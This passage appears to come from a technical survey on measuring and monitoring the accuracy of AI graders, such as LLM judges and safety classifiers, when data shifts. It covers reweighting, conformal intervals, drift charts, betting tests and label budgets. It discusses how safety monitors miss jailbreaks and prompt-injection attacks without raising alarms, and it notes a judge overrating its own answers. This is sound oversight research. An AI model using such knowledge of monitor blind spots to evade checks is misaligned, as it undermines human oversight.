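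The second row follows from the first. Dividing the gap of −0.127 by Mistral Large's $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers gives about −0.33. The gap already had the wrong sign, and the correction made it more than twice as large. The true value was well outside the corrected estimate's interval.

Fiedler's remedy is to label some answers from each model. Using these labels in the Rogan-Gladen formula removes the false certainty, but the intervals are too wide to be useful because the judges' $J$ on Gemma 3's answers was only 0.09 and 0.18. PPI++ gets the direction right by relying mostly on the labels, but its estimates are about three times too large, and three of its four intervals miss the true value. All four estimates come from a single random split of the questions, so one unlucky split may have affected them all.

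On maths, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in $J$ between them was not significant. Estimates from the shared check set still put Qwen ahead by 0.089 and 0.057, with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ estimated the gap at less than 0.01 with either judge.

A comparison of raw pass rates can also look accurate by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. Its estimate of the gap between the two models, 2.5 percentage points, was almost exactly right because both pass rates were too high by about 39 points.

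PPI++ performs better, but Fiedler proves that it can't keep this advantage if models share a check set. When the labels come from another model, the only value of $\lambda$ that removes the bias is $1/J$, and with that value PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction. To stay stable, PPI++ needs separate labels for each model, and those labels go out of date if the model's answers change later.

### Reweighting the old labels

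Under covariate shift, every old label is still right, but the check set has too many cases of some kinds and too few of others. The owner can compensate by giving each labelled case $x$ the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

In the earlier example, 60% of the old mistakes were plain and 40% persuasive, while the new mistakes were 20% plain and 80% persuasive. The weights are therefore 1/3 for plain mistakes and 2 for persuasive ones, and the weighted specificity is 0.6 × 1/3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.50, which equals the specificity on the new mistakes. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) states the general result that, with exact weights, the weighted average of any measure of error on the old cases equals its average on the new ones, provided the old population includes every kind of case in the new one.

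The exact weights for text are unknown. The usual way to estimate them is to train a classifier to tell old texts from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and assigns a text a probability $q$ of being new, the weight is $q/(1-q)$. But the classifier can use almost any difference between old and new texts, such as topic, layout or a favourite phrase, even if that difference has nothing to do with the grader's mistakes. An old text with a 99% probability of being new gets a weight of 99, and one with a 1% probability gets about 0.01, so a few labels can determine the result.

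Afrin and Shihab tried using estimated weights to transfer a judge's calibration from one kind of task to another. The weights worked on artificial shifts they built to test the method, but not between real tasks. They attribute the failure to representing the text as counts of words and word pairs. The small sample may matter just as much, because each classifier learned from only 24 old and 16 new questions. As they point out, such a failure doesn't prove that the relation between cases and labels has changed. The cause may instead be wrong weights, too little data or old cases that differ too much from the new ones.

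Landesberg and Narayan had a better source of weights. They could look up the probability each language model assigned to a response, so they divided the new model's probability by the original's instead of training a classifier. These ratios easily become extreme. If each of 500 tokens is 2% more likely under the new model, the response gets a weight of about 20,000. For three models that differed from the original, the weighted responses were as informative as an equally weighted sample less than 1% as large. For a copy of the original model run with a different random seed, the figure was 26% when it should have been 100%, which shows that the recorded probabilities were themselves unreliable.

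Smoothing the weights raised these figures above 80% but did not help with ranking the models. The weighted estimates put pairs of models in the right order 47% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to the original model rarely writing the sort of response typical of the others, which weighting cannot correct because it does not add the missing responses. Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated judge ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

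### Conformal intervals

Some owners need a range for each score instead of an average over many. *Conformal prediction* provides one without assumptions about how the grader works. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies it to judges that give ratings. In the simplest version, the owner takes 99 essays that both the judge and a person have scored, and sorts the gaps between the two scores. If the 90th smallest gap is 1.5 points, the range for each new essay is the judge's score plus or minus 1.5. On average, these ranges contain the human score at least 90% of the time.

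The guarantee requires the old and new essays to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Distribution shift breaks this condition. If 30% of the new essays have gaps above 1.5, the ranges will contain only 70% of the human scores, even though they will be as narrow as before.

Weighted conformal prediction restores the guarantee under covariate shift by weighting each old gap by $w(x)$, so it has the same difficulty with text. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (ICML 2026) argues that full texts contain too much information for this weighting. It proposes reducing each input to a small structured state that explains the judge's errors, then weighting by how common each state is among the old and new cases. It reports coverage closer to the target than earlier methods achieved when the graded model, response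 style or topic changed.

This guarantee holds only to the extent that the state captures what affects the judge's errors. If the state records length and topic but the new answers differ in how persuasive their mistakes are, the weights will be close to 1 and the ranges will be too narrow. Choosing the state is therefore the same problem as choosing classes of cases, discussed earlier.

### A few labels from the new cases

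Landesberg and Narayan propose testing whether an old calibration still works before relying on it. Their transport test starts from a function $f$, fitted on old labels, that converts a judge's score into an expected true score. The owner then labels perhaps 50 to 200 responses from the new model and checks whether the average of

$$\text{true score} - f(\text{judge's score})$$

is zero. If it is clearly not zero, the owner should refit $f$ on new labels or refuse to report a score for that model.

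They tried the test on responses to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge and GPT-5 supplied the "true" scores, so the experiment measures agreement with a stronger model rather than with people. The calibration, which came from Llama 3.3 70B, passed the test on a copy of that model, the same model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed on a model instructed to be unhelpful, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate experiment on code, GPT-4o mini also failed the test as a judge of its own answers, which it overrated by 0.065.

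Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average, as they can in the expected calibration error. Small samples also miss moderate errors. For pass-or-fail verdicts from the marker, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an error of about 16 points with 50 labels, or about 8 points with 200.

If the owner has new labels anyway, it may be better to use them directly for the estimate. When 80 of 100 randomly sampled new answers are correct, the estimated share is 80%, with a margin of about eight points, however the population has shifted. Prediction-powered inference can then narrow that margin by using the marker's verdicts on the remaining answers, because the check set now comes from the same population as those answers.

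Afrin and Shihab found that very few labels from a new task were enough to improve calibration. They measured 13 judges on eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to summarisation, and tried various adjustments to each judge's stated confidence. A two-parameter adjustment fitted on the old task harmed calibration in 34% of transfers to a new one. A one-parameter adjustment fitted on 16 labels from the new task harmed it in 9%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an adjustment with fewer parameters can go wrong in fewer ways.

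They also tested a rule that rejects an old calibration based on how much the share of correct answers changes between tasks. The rule rarely raised false alarms, but it detected only 13% of failures even with 1,024 labels, several times the number needed to fit a new calibration.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Without new labels, an accuracy estimate can draw only on the new texts, the grader's verdicts on them and what is known about the old cases. All of this can be identical in two situations where the grader's accuracy differs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new answers cite an obscure source, and the grader passes all 100. If it is right about 800 of the remaining 900 answers, its accuracy is 90% if the sources support those 100 answers and 80% if they don't. Any method that uses only the available data will give the same estimate in both situations, so it must be wrong by at least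 five percentage points in one of them.

Someone could look up the sources, but that would mean labelling the new answers. The owner could assume that the second world is unlikely because the sources cited in old answers were usually sound. That may be reasonable, but the new answers provide no evidence for it.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new cases can be determined only if the data and the assumed kind of shift also determine the true labels' probabilities. Suppose two graders differ only in that one passes all the answers in some group and the other fails them all. The difference between their accuracies is enough to calculate what share of that group is correct. A method that could find any grader's accuracy without labels could therefore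 also label the answers.

It also isn't enough to know that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift. Garg and colleagues show this with overlapping bell curves, and answer length illustrates the same point. Suppose half the old answers were long, and that 80% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones were correct. Among the new answers, 65% are long, which either kind of shift could explain equally well. Under covariate shift, long answers are still correct 80% of the time and short ones 20%, so 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 59% of the new answers are correct. Under label shift, 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones are still long, so 75% of the new answers must be correct for 65% to be long.

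### Estimates from confidence

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, assumes that when a classifier's accuracy falls, its confidence falls correspondingly. Suppose a grader is right on 80% of the check set, and its owner finds that 80% of its verdicts on that set have confidence above 0.65. If 70% of its verdicts on the new cases have confidence above 0.65, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

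They tested it on image and text classifiers, using labels from the new data only to score the estimates. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points. It also includes two simpler methods. One uses the classifier's average confidence as the estimated accuracy, and the other uses how often two separately trained copies of the classifier disagree as the estimated error rate.

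| New cases | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, collected anew or in other styles | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments, sorted by toxicity | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Animals, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, unfamiliar subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, unfamiliar subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

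The method was more accurate than the others in every row, but its errors were large where the new images belonged to subgroups missing from the training data. For graders, the equivalent of a missing subgroup is a new kind of attack or mistake. The prompt-injection detectors that Biswas studied were confident about the attacks they missed, so a method that treats high confidence as a sign of accuracy would probably count many of those misses as correct verdicts.

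### Estimates from agreement

Agreement between graders can reveal their accuracy if their mistakes are independent. Write $a_i$ for the accuracy of grader $i$, and suppose it is the same for correct and wrong answers. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $g_{ij}$ satisfies

$$2g_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

Three graders give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If the three pairs of graders agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of cases, one solution is accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well, and the owner has to rule them out by assuming that the graders are mostly better than chance.

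Shared mistakes are a more realistic concern. Suppose we add cases on which the same three graders all make the same mistake, and these make up 10% of the new total. Because the graders agree on the added cases, the equations now give accuracies of about 90%, 83% and 74%, while the true figures are 81%, 72% and 63%. Kim and colleagues found that when two language models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, so estimates of this kind will tend to be too high for graders built on similar models.

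In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) use logical constraints as well as agreement between classifiers to estimate accuracy. If one classifier labels something a city and another labels it an animal, at least one of them is wrong. Their accuracy estimates came within a few percent of the truth on four real datasets. Constraints could also be used with some graders. If a question has only one correct answer and a grader passes two different final answers to it, at least one of those passes is a mistake, even if all related models agree with the grader. Such contradictions establish a minimum number of errors, but they can't detect a grader that passes the same wrong answer every time.

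### Estimates from a second model

In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) study safety classifiers in settings where users have been promised that no person will read their messages. They train a second model on labelled public data to predict whether each of the classifier's decisions is right, and test it on 13 datasets, holding each one out of training in turn.

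The best version gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples. The simplest baseline for predicting correctness, assuming that the classifier is always right, would be correct 58% of the time for Granite Guardian, 68% for Qwen3Guard and 69% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. GPT-5.4 was correct up to 84%, 79% and 83% of the time, respectively. The improvement was uneven, and for Qwen3Guard each version of the method helped on only six to eight of the 13 datasets.

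Predicting whether a known verdict is right is equivalent to predicting the true label, so GPT-5.4 is in effect a second, better safety classifier. Its error rates can also shift, and it will mark the first classifier's wrong verdicts as correct whenever it makes the same mistakes.

Faulkner and colleagues advise against using the predictions to estimate a classifier's overall accuracy. The best of the versions that gave probabilities, which did not include GPT-5.4, still had a calibration error of about 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets. The probabilities were more useful for ranking decisions. The three classifiers were wrong on 33% to 44% of all cases, but keeping only the 38% to 52% of decisions ranked most reliable reduced the error rate to 15%. The researchers could find the right cut-off because they had labels. A classifier's owner without labels could still send the lowest-ranked decisions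 to a stronger classifier first, but would not know the error rate among the rest.

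## Detecting drift in a grader that is in use

An accuracy estimate describes a grader at one time, but the users, the graded model, the grading policy or the grader itself may change afterwards. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that, for a language-model judge, such changes turn writing the prompt from a one-time task into continuing maintenance. To detect these changes, an owner can set an alarm on the incoming cases, the grader's scores or its errors. Only an alarm on errors needs true labels, so owners may prefer to rely on the other two.

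### Inputs, scores and errors

The answer-marker has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it passes 60% of answers when half of them are correct. If a better model starts writing the answers, making the same kinds of mistakes as the old one but getting 80% of answers right, the pass rate rises to 78%. The texts also look different, so alarms on the inputs and the scores would both go off, even though the marker's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed and its accuracy has risen.

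Now suppose the old model stays, but the school stops counting answers without working as correct. A fifth of the previously correct answers have no working, and the marker still passes these as often as the others. The answers and the pass rate stay the same, so neither alarm goes off, but the marker's specificity has fallen to 0.6.

The pass rate can also stay the same when the cases change. If only 25% of the answers are correct and the wrong ones are persuasive enough to lower specificity to 0.5, the grader still passes 60% of them all.

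| | Do the answers look different? | Pass rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation | | 60% | 80% |
| Better model, same kinds of mistakes | Yes | 78% | 86% |
| Stricter rule, same answers | No | 60% | 72% |
| Fewer correct answers, more persuasive mistakes | Perhaps | 60% | 60% |

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should go off only for harmful shifts, meaning those that raise the error rate more than the owner will tolerate. They took a network trained on clean pictures of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. The only distortion that consistently and seriously reduced the network's accuracy was moving the digit within the picture, which looks like the mildest one to a person. How different the inputs look is therefore a poor guide to how much a shift harms accuracy.

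### Charts of errors

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and is common in factory quality control. Suppose the owner of a safety classifier obtains true labels for some harmful texts and wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8. A miss is twice as likely at the lower sensitivity, so each miss adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 to a running total. A hit is slightly less likely, so each hit adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12. The total can't go below zero:

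$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is 0.69 or −0.12. With an alarm at 3, a bad run of eight harmful texts might look like this:

| Result | Hit | Miss | Miss | Hit | Miss | Miss | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.96 | 2.65 | 2.54 | 3.23 |

While sensitivity is 0.9, hits lower the total more overall than misses raise it, so the total stays close to zero most of the time. If sensitivity falls to 0.8, the total rises by about 0.04 per text on average. With the alarm set at 3, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 630 harmful texts and takes about 53 harmful texts to detect the fall. Setting the alarm at 4 reduces false alarms to about one in 1,700 but lengthens the delay to about 73.

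Specificity and sensitivity need separate charts, because a chart of overall accuracy could easily hide a fall in sensitivity. If 1% of texts are harmful, a fall in sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

CUSUM works best if the owner can say in advance how large a fall matters. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) doesn't require this. It tracks the error rate since monitoring began and records the lowest level reached. It gives a warning when the rate is about two standard deviations above that level and an alarm at about three. Because the rate averages new errors with all earlier results, DDM reacts more slowly after a long period of good performance. If sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8 after 1,000 harmful texts, DDM needs roughly 240 more to raise an alarm, compared with about 640 if the fall comes after 10,000.

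Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) avoids this by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent results and splits it into an older and a newer part at many points. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, ADWIN drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after it changes.

### Tests on scores and inputs

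Without labels, the owner can still test whether recent scores have the same distribution as scores from the original check. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of scores below each possible value $x$ and takes the largest difference:

$$D = \max_x \bigl|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\bigr|.$$

Suppose 90% of 500 reference scores are below 0.2, but only 70% of the latest 100 are. Then $D$ is at least 0.20. If the score distribution had not changed, a single comparison of samples this size would give a $D$ above 0.15 only about 5% of the time.

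Inputs are harder to compare because a text has no natural order. A kernel two-sample test starts from a measure of similarity, $k$, between the embeddings of two texts, which is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for texts far apart. It then calculates

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{old, old}) + \overline{k}(\text{new, new}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{old, new}),$$

where each bar denotes an average over pairs. If texts within each group have an average similarity of 0.6 and texts from different groups 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. If both groups came from the same population, it would be close to zero. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the owner shuffles the texts between the groups many times and recalculates.

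The kernel test can detect new kinds of text even when the distribution of scores hasn't changed. But it will also detect a change of topic or writing style that has no effect on the grader's errors.

### Checking after every case

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single run of a test. If a grader hasn't drifted, testing it on fresh data every day for two weeks still gives a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one false alarm. In *Who Drifted* (2026), Li ran an ordinary 5% test on a sliding window of judge errors after every new observation. The test raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

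The owner could divide the 5% among all the planned tests, for example by giving each test half the allowance of the one before. This keeps the overall rate at 5%, but the later tests become so strict that they miss real changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that even a gentler division was much less efficient than a method designed for continuous checking.

One such method imagines a gambler who bets that the grader has got worse. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes some of it on each labelled harmful text. A miss doubles the money and a hit multiplies it by 8/9. If sensitivity is still 0.9, the bets are fair, because

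$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 1.$$

Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler who makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in $c$ chance of ever multiplying the starting money by $c$. An owner who raises the alarm when the money reaches 20 times the starting amount can therefore check after every text and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

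This game is closely related to CUSUM. The logarithms of 2 and 8/9 are 0.69 and −0.12, and the logarithm of 20 is 3.0. A CUSUM chart with an alarm at 3 is therefore the same game, except that the gambler's money is topped up to 1 whenever it falls below that. The top-ups make the game unfair, so a false alarm will eventually occur. Without them, the gambler may have almost nothing left when the grader deteriorates. After 1,000 harmful texts at a sensitivity of 0.9, the logarithm of the money is about −37. If the sensitivity then fell to 0.8, it would take about 900 more harmful texts to reach the alarm, whereas CUSUM would need about 53.

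The bets are fair only if the owner knows the original error rate or average score. Leong simulated a betting test on safety classifiers' scores. The test raised false alarms on at most 0.8% of streams for any classifier when it used the exact average, and on up to 4.5% when it used an average estimated from 500 scores.

Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper bound on the original error rate from a labelled sample, and a lower bound on the new error rate that remains valid however often the owner checks it. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerated increase. If the original error rate was 10%, with an upper bound of 12.5%, and the owner tolerates an increase of five percentage points, the lower bound on the new rate has to pass 17.5%. The method allows the new rate to change over time, but the test then tracks its average since monitoring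 began, so a long period with few errors can delay the alarm.

### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale is a betting test for any change in the data. Each new case gets a strangeness score, such as the distance between the model's prediction and the true label. Its p-value is the share of cases so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If new and old cases come from the same population, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no bet on them makes money on average.

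Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the gambler's money by

$$1 + \epsilon\,(p - 0.5),$$

where $\epsilon$ is −1, 0 or 1. With $\epsilon = -1$, a strange case with a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the money by 1.48, and an ordinary one with a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. A run of strange cases makes the gambler rich, and Ville's theorem limits false alarms as before.

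One problem with conformal martingales is that they also react to harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested them on simulated data and found that they reacted in much the same way to a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. The martingales did not detect a shift that had happened before monitoring began, because there were no unshifted cases to compare with the new ones. A martingale's value can also start to fall again once the shifted cases have become normal.

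Prinster and colleagues run two martingales to try to avoid alarms on mild shifts. The first uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, the system reweights the old cases to resemble the new ones, as in the weighted conformal prediction described earlier. The second tests whether the model's errors still look normal after this reweighting, and if they do, the system raises no alarm. If both martingales detect a change, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to work. If only the second does, the relation between cases and labels has probably changed, as when the school introduced its stricter rule.

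In their experiments on three tables of numerical data, this method detected changes in that relation after an average of 116 to 190 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 537 to 803 cases with a comparable limit on false alarms. Part of the difference is that the slower test needs evidence that the error rate has risen, while the martingale needs only evidence of a change that the reweighting did not correct for. Both methods need true labels to look for errors, so neither avoids labeling, which is the main expense.

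### The cost of labels

How many labels does it take to notice that sensitivity has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8? For a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the usual approximation gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.84\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 \approx 69.$$

The 69 cases must all be positive, because sensitivity can't be measured on negative cases. If 1% of the traffic is harmful, the owner has to label about 6,900 randomly chosen texts to find them. At 100 labels a day, that would take more than two months. Detecting a fall to 0.85 would take about 250 positive cases, or 25,000 random texts. The owner would need even more labels in practice, because the calculation treats the original sensitivity as known exactly. Monitoring specificity takes far fewer labels, since 99 of every 100 random texts are negative cases.

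*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) notes that a label budget fixed in advance can waste labels or run out too soon, because the number needed depends on the size of the change. A test that the owner can stop at any time avoids this and usually finds serious problems sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method has a shorter expected delay when the increase in error is larger.

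Another way to save labels is to apply prediction-powered inference repeatedly over time, with a second model labelling the unlabelled cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this on a language model that answered exam-style questions, in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. From step 200 they added questions that the model would probably get wrong, and by step 280 its average error had passed the allowed limit. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled questions. A monitor that used only the true labels raised the alarm at about step 530, while one that also used the second model's labels raised it at about step 500, saving about 30 true labels. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at about step 450. The savings are worthwhile but modest, and they depend on a second model that is good at the task.

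### Choosing which cases to label

Labelling the cases most likely to be positive should find positives with fewer labels than labelling at random, but it can bias the result. Suppose a safety classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 processes 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 900 of the harmful texts and 4,950 harmless ones. About 15% of the flagged texts are harmful, so an owner who labels only flagged texts will need about 450 labels to find 69 harmful ones. Because the classifier flagged all 69, its measured sensitivity will be 100% whatever its true sensitivity is.

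The owner therefore has to label some of the passed texts too. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that randomly selects arriving cases to send to a person, within a limit on the long-run share sent. If the owner knows each case's probability $\pi$ of being chosen, counting each labelled case $1/\pi$ times removes the bias. For example, if the owner labels 10% of the flags and 1% of the passes, they should find about 90 hits and one miss. These represent 90/0.1 = 900 hits and 1/0.01 = 100 misses, so the estimated sensitivity is 0.9.

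That estimate rests on a single miss. Estimated sensitivity would have been 100% if the sample had contained no misses and 82% if it had contained two. Finding one miss among randomly chosen passes takes about 940 labels, so weighting alone doesn't remove the need for extensive labeling.

The grader's scores may help the owner find misses with fewer labels. If 80 of the 100 misses are among the 2,000 passed texts with the highest scores, the owner will find one miss per 25 labels in that group, on average. This works only if the grader tends to score missed harmful texts higher than harmless ones. One prompt-injection detector tended to score the behaviour-changing instructions that Biswas tested slightly lower than harmless texts. The owner should therefore also keep sampling low-scoring texts, since a new kind of attack may appear only among them.

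Netflix uses a form of targeted sampling for judges that check short explanations of why it recommends a film or series. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* that people rate about 300 explanations a week, chosen partly by the judge's decision and with a preference for newer titles. If a judge's agreement with people falls too far, the company retunes it after a human review. The ratings also go into the judges' benchmark, in which 54% of the explanations originally failed, far more than in ordinary output. Raw agreement on such a balanced set does not measure how often a judge agrees with people on live traffic. Newer titles are also over-represented, so the results need weighting before anyone uses them as an average for the whole catalogue.

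### A monitor for safety classifiers

Labels from live traffic often arrive late or not at all, so Leong tested how well an owner could monitor safety classifiers' scores without labels. The four classifiers were fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and the larger Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish or real jailbreak prompts. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the test on 50 streams without a shift and recorded the largest value in each.

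The monitor succeeded on 694 of 800 streams (86.8%), meaning that it raised an alarm only after the new prompts began and raised no alarm on a matching stream without them. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The other 106 streams all failed because of false alarms rather than missed shifts. The monitor either raised the alarm too early or also raised one on the matching stream.

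As Leong acknowledges, these results measure how well the alarm detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Because the prompts changed from harmless to mostly harmful, even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed completely and set off the alarm. The alarm would have stayed silent for a classifier that missed every attack by giving harmful prompts the same scores as harmless ones. In one of the five kinds of shift, the alarm went off even though the software had cut long prompts after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two-thirds of them.

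Small shifts were harder to detect. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of the traffic was of the new kind. A CUSUM chart of the scores reached the same detection rate when only 4% of the traffic was new, though it took about 930 prompts. Whether the chart would be usable in practice is unclear, because on mixed traffic its false-alarm rate barely changed in one run and rose to nearly 100% in another.

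Mixed traffic also raised the false alarm rate of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. When Leong combined harmless prompts from several sources, including ordinary chat, computer code and creative writing, and ran them through DeBERTa, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. Before the test, Leong had removed prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. If those prompts really were harmless, DeBERTa had wrongly flagged most of the creative writing, and the test of the score monitor excluded the prompts that showed this.

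Leong also tried to adapt the classifiers after an alarm by reweighting old labelled cases to resemble the new prompts. For three of the four classifiers, this failed without an error message. The embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the model that estimated the weights could separate old from new prompts perfectly. It therefore gave every old case the lowest weight allowed, 0.1. Equal weights have no effect on an average, so the system behaved almost as though it had not adapted.

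The usual diagnostic made this failure look like success. The effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

falls when a few cases have very large weights, which is the problem people normally look for. Here it was at its maximum of 300. Reducing the embeddings to 32 numbers let the weights differ again. On the jailbreak prompts, the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets that contained the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, against a target of 90%. But all the old cases were harmless and all the new ones were labelled harmful, so this was not the covariate shift that reweighting is meant to correct, and the improvement may not carry over to a real one.

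### Regrading a fixed reference set

A change in the grader itself often takes much less work to detect. The owner keeps a fixed set of cases and has the current grader mark them again at regular intervals. The cases never change, so any lasting change in the results must come from the grader, its prompt or its settings. If a grader normally gives the same verdict each time it marks a case, and an update alters 3% of its verdicts, a set of 100 similar cases has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of containing at least one altered verdict. The owner needs no new labels, but does need the original ones to tell whether the new verdicts are better. If the grader's verdicts vary from run to run, the owner first has to measure how much they vary without an update.

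Li uses such a set to work out why a product's scores have changed. A cheap judge scores every output, and a stronger judge scores some of them to correct the cheap one. The stronger judge also regularly rescores a set of items with fixed human labels, and a betting test tracks the difference between its scores and those labels to detect whether the judge has changed. If this test raises an alarm before the product monitor does, or within a fixed number of items afterwards, the system attributes the change in scores to the stronger judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product.

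Li tested this on a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised scores by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system detected the switch in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. After a change to a stricter prompt, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs when it waited up to 300 items for the second alarm. Most of the risk of error comes from timing, because the product monitor may raise its alarm long before the system has rescored enough reference items. Rescoring them more often helps but costs more. The rule also attributes the change to the judge whenever both alarms go off close together, so it would miss a product that got worse at the same time.

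A reference set can't show that the live cases have changed. If a new model's mistakes are more persuasive and the marker's specificity on live cases falls from 0.7 to 0.5, its specificity on the old set will still be 0.7. Li's system could go wrong in this case without raising an alarm, because the marker would pass more answers and the product would seem to have improved. A reference set can also miss a change in the grader that affects only kinds of case missing from the set, and it loses its value if its cases end up in the grader's training data.

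The Netflix system shows why both fixed and fresh cases are useful. Kong and colleagues treat a sustained fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the model writing the explanations has got worse, not that the judge has drifted. But a judge that had become stricter would produce the same fall. Regrading old explanations would reveal a stricter judge. If the old verdicts had not changed, people would still have to rate some of the new drafts to find out whether the new drafts were worse or were good explanations of a kind the judge wrongly rejects.

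## Combining the verdicts of several graders

Someone who doubts one grader can add others and use the majority verdict. This can work very well if the graders make mistakes on different cases, but language models often make mistakes on the same ones.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of graders each give the right verdict with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

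$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If each grader's accuracy $p$ is above one half, the majority's accuracy $P_n$ rises with every pair of graders added and approaches 1. For three graders with an accuracy of 0.8, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two are right with probability 0.384, so the majority is right with probability 0.896. This probability rises to 0.942 with five such graders and 0.980 with nine.

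Adding two graders changes the result only if the existing majority is a single vote and both new graders vote against it. Suppose the existing votes were tied until the last one, and each grader is independently right with probability $p$. The new pair then turns a wrong result into a right one with probability $(1-p)p^2$, and a right result into a wrong one with probability $p(1-p)^2$. When $p$ is 0.8, the first is four times as likely.

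If $p$ is below one half, the same argument shows that extra graders make things worse. This can happen on some cases even when the graders are good overall. Recall the answer-marker that correctly fails 90% of plain mistakes but only 40% of persuasive ones. Suppose several such markers vote, and their errors are independent within each kind of mistake. The table shows the share of wrong answers that the majority correctly fails:

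| Markers | Plain mistakes | Persuasive mistakes | Old mix (60% plain) | New mix (20% plain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 35% | 72% | 48% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 27% | 71% | 41% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 60% | 20% |

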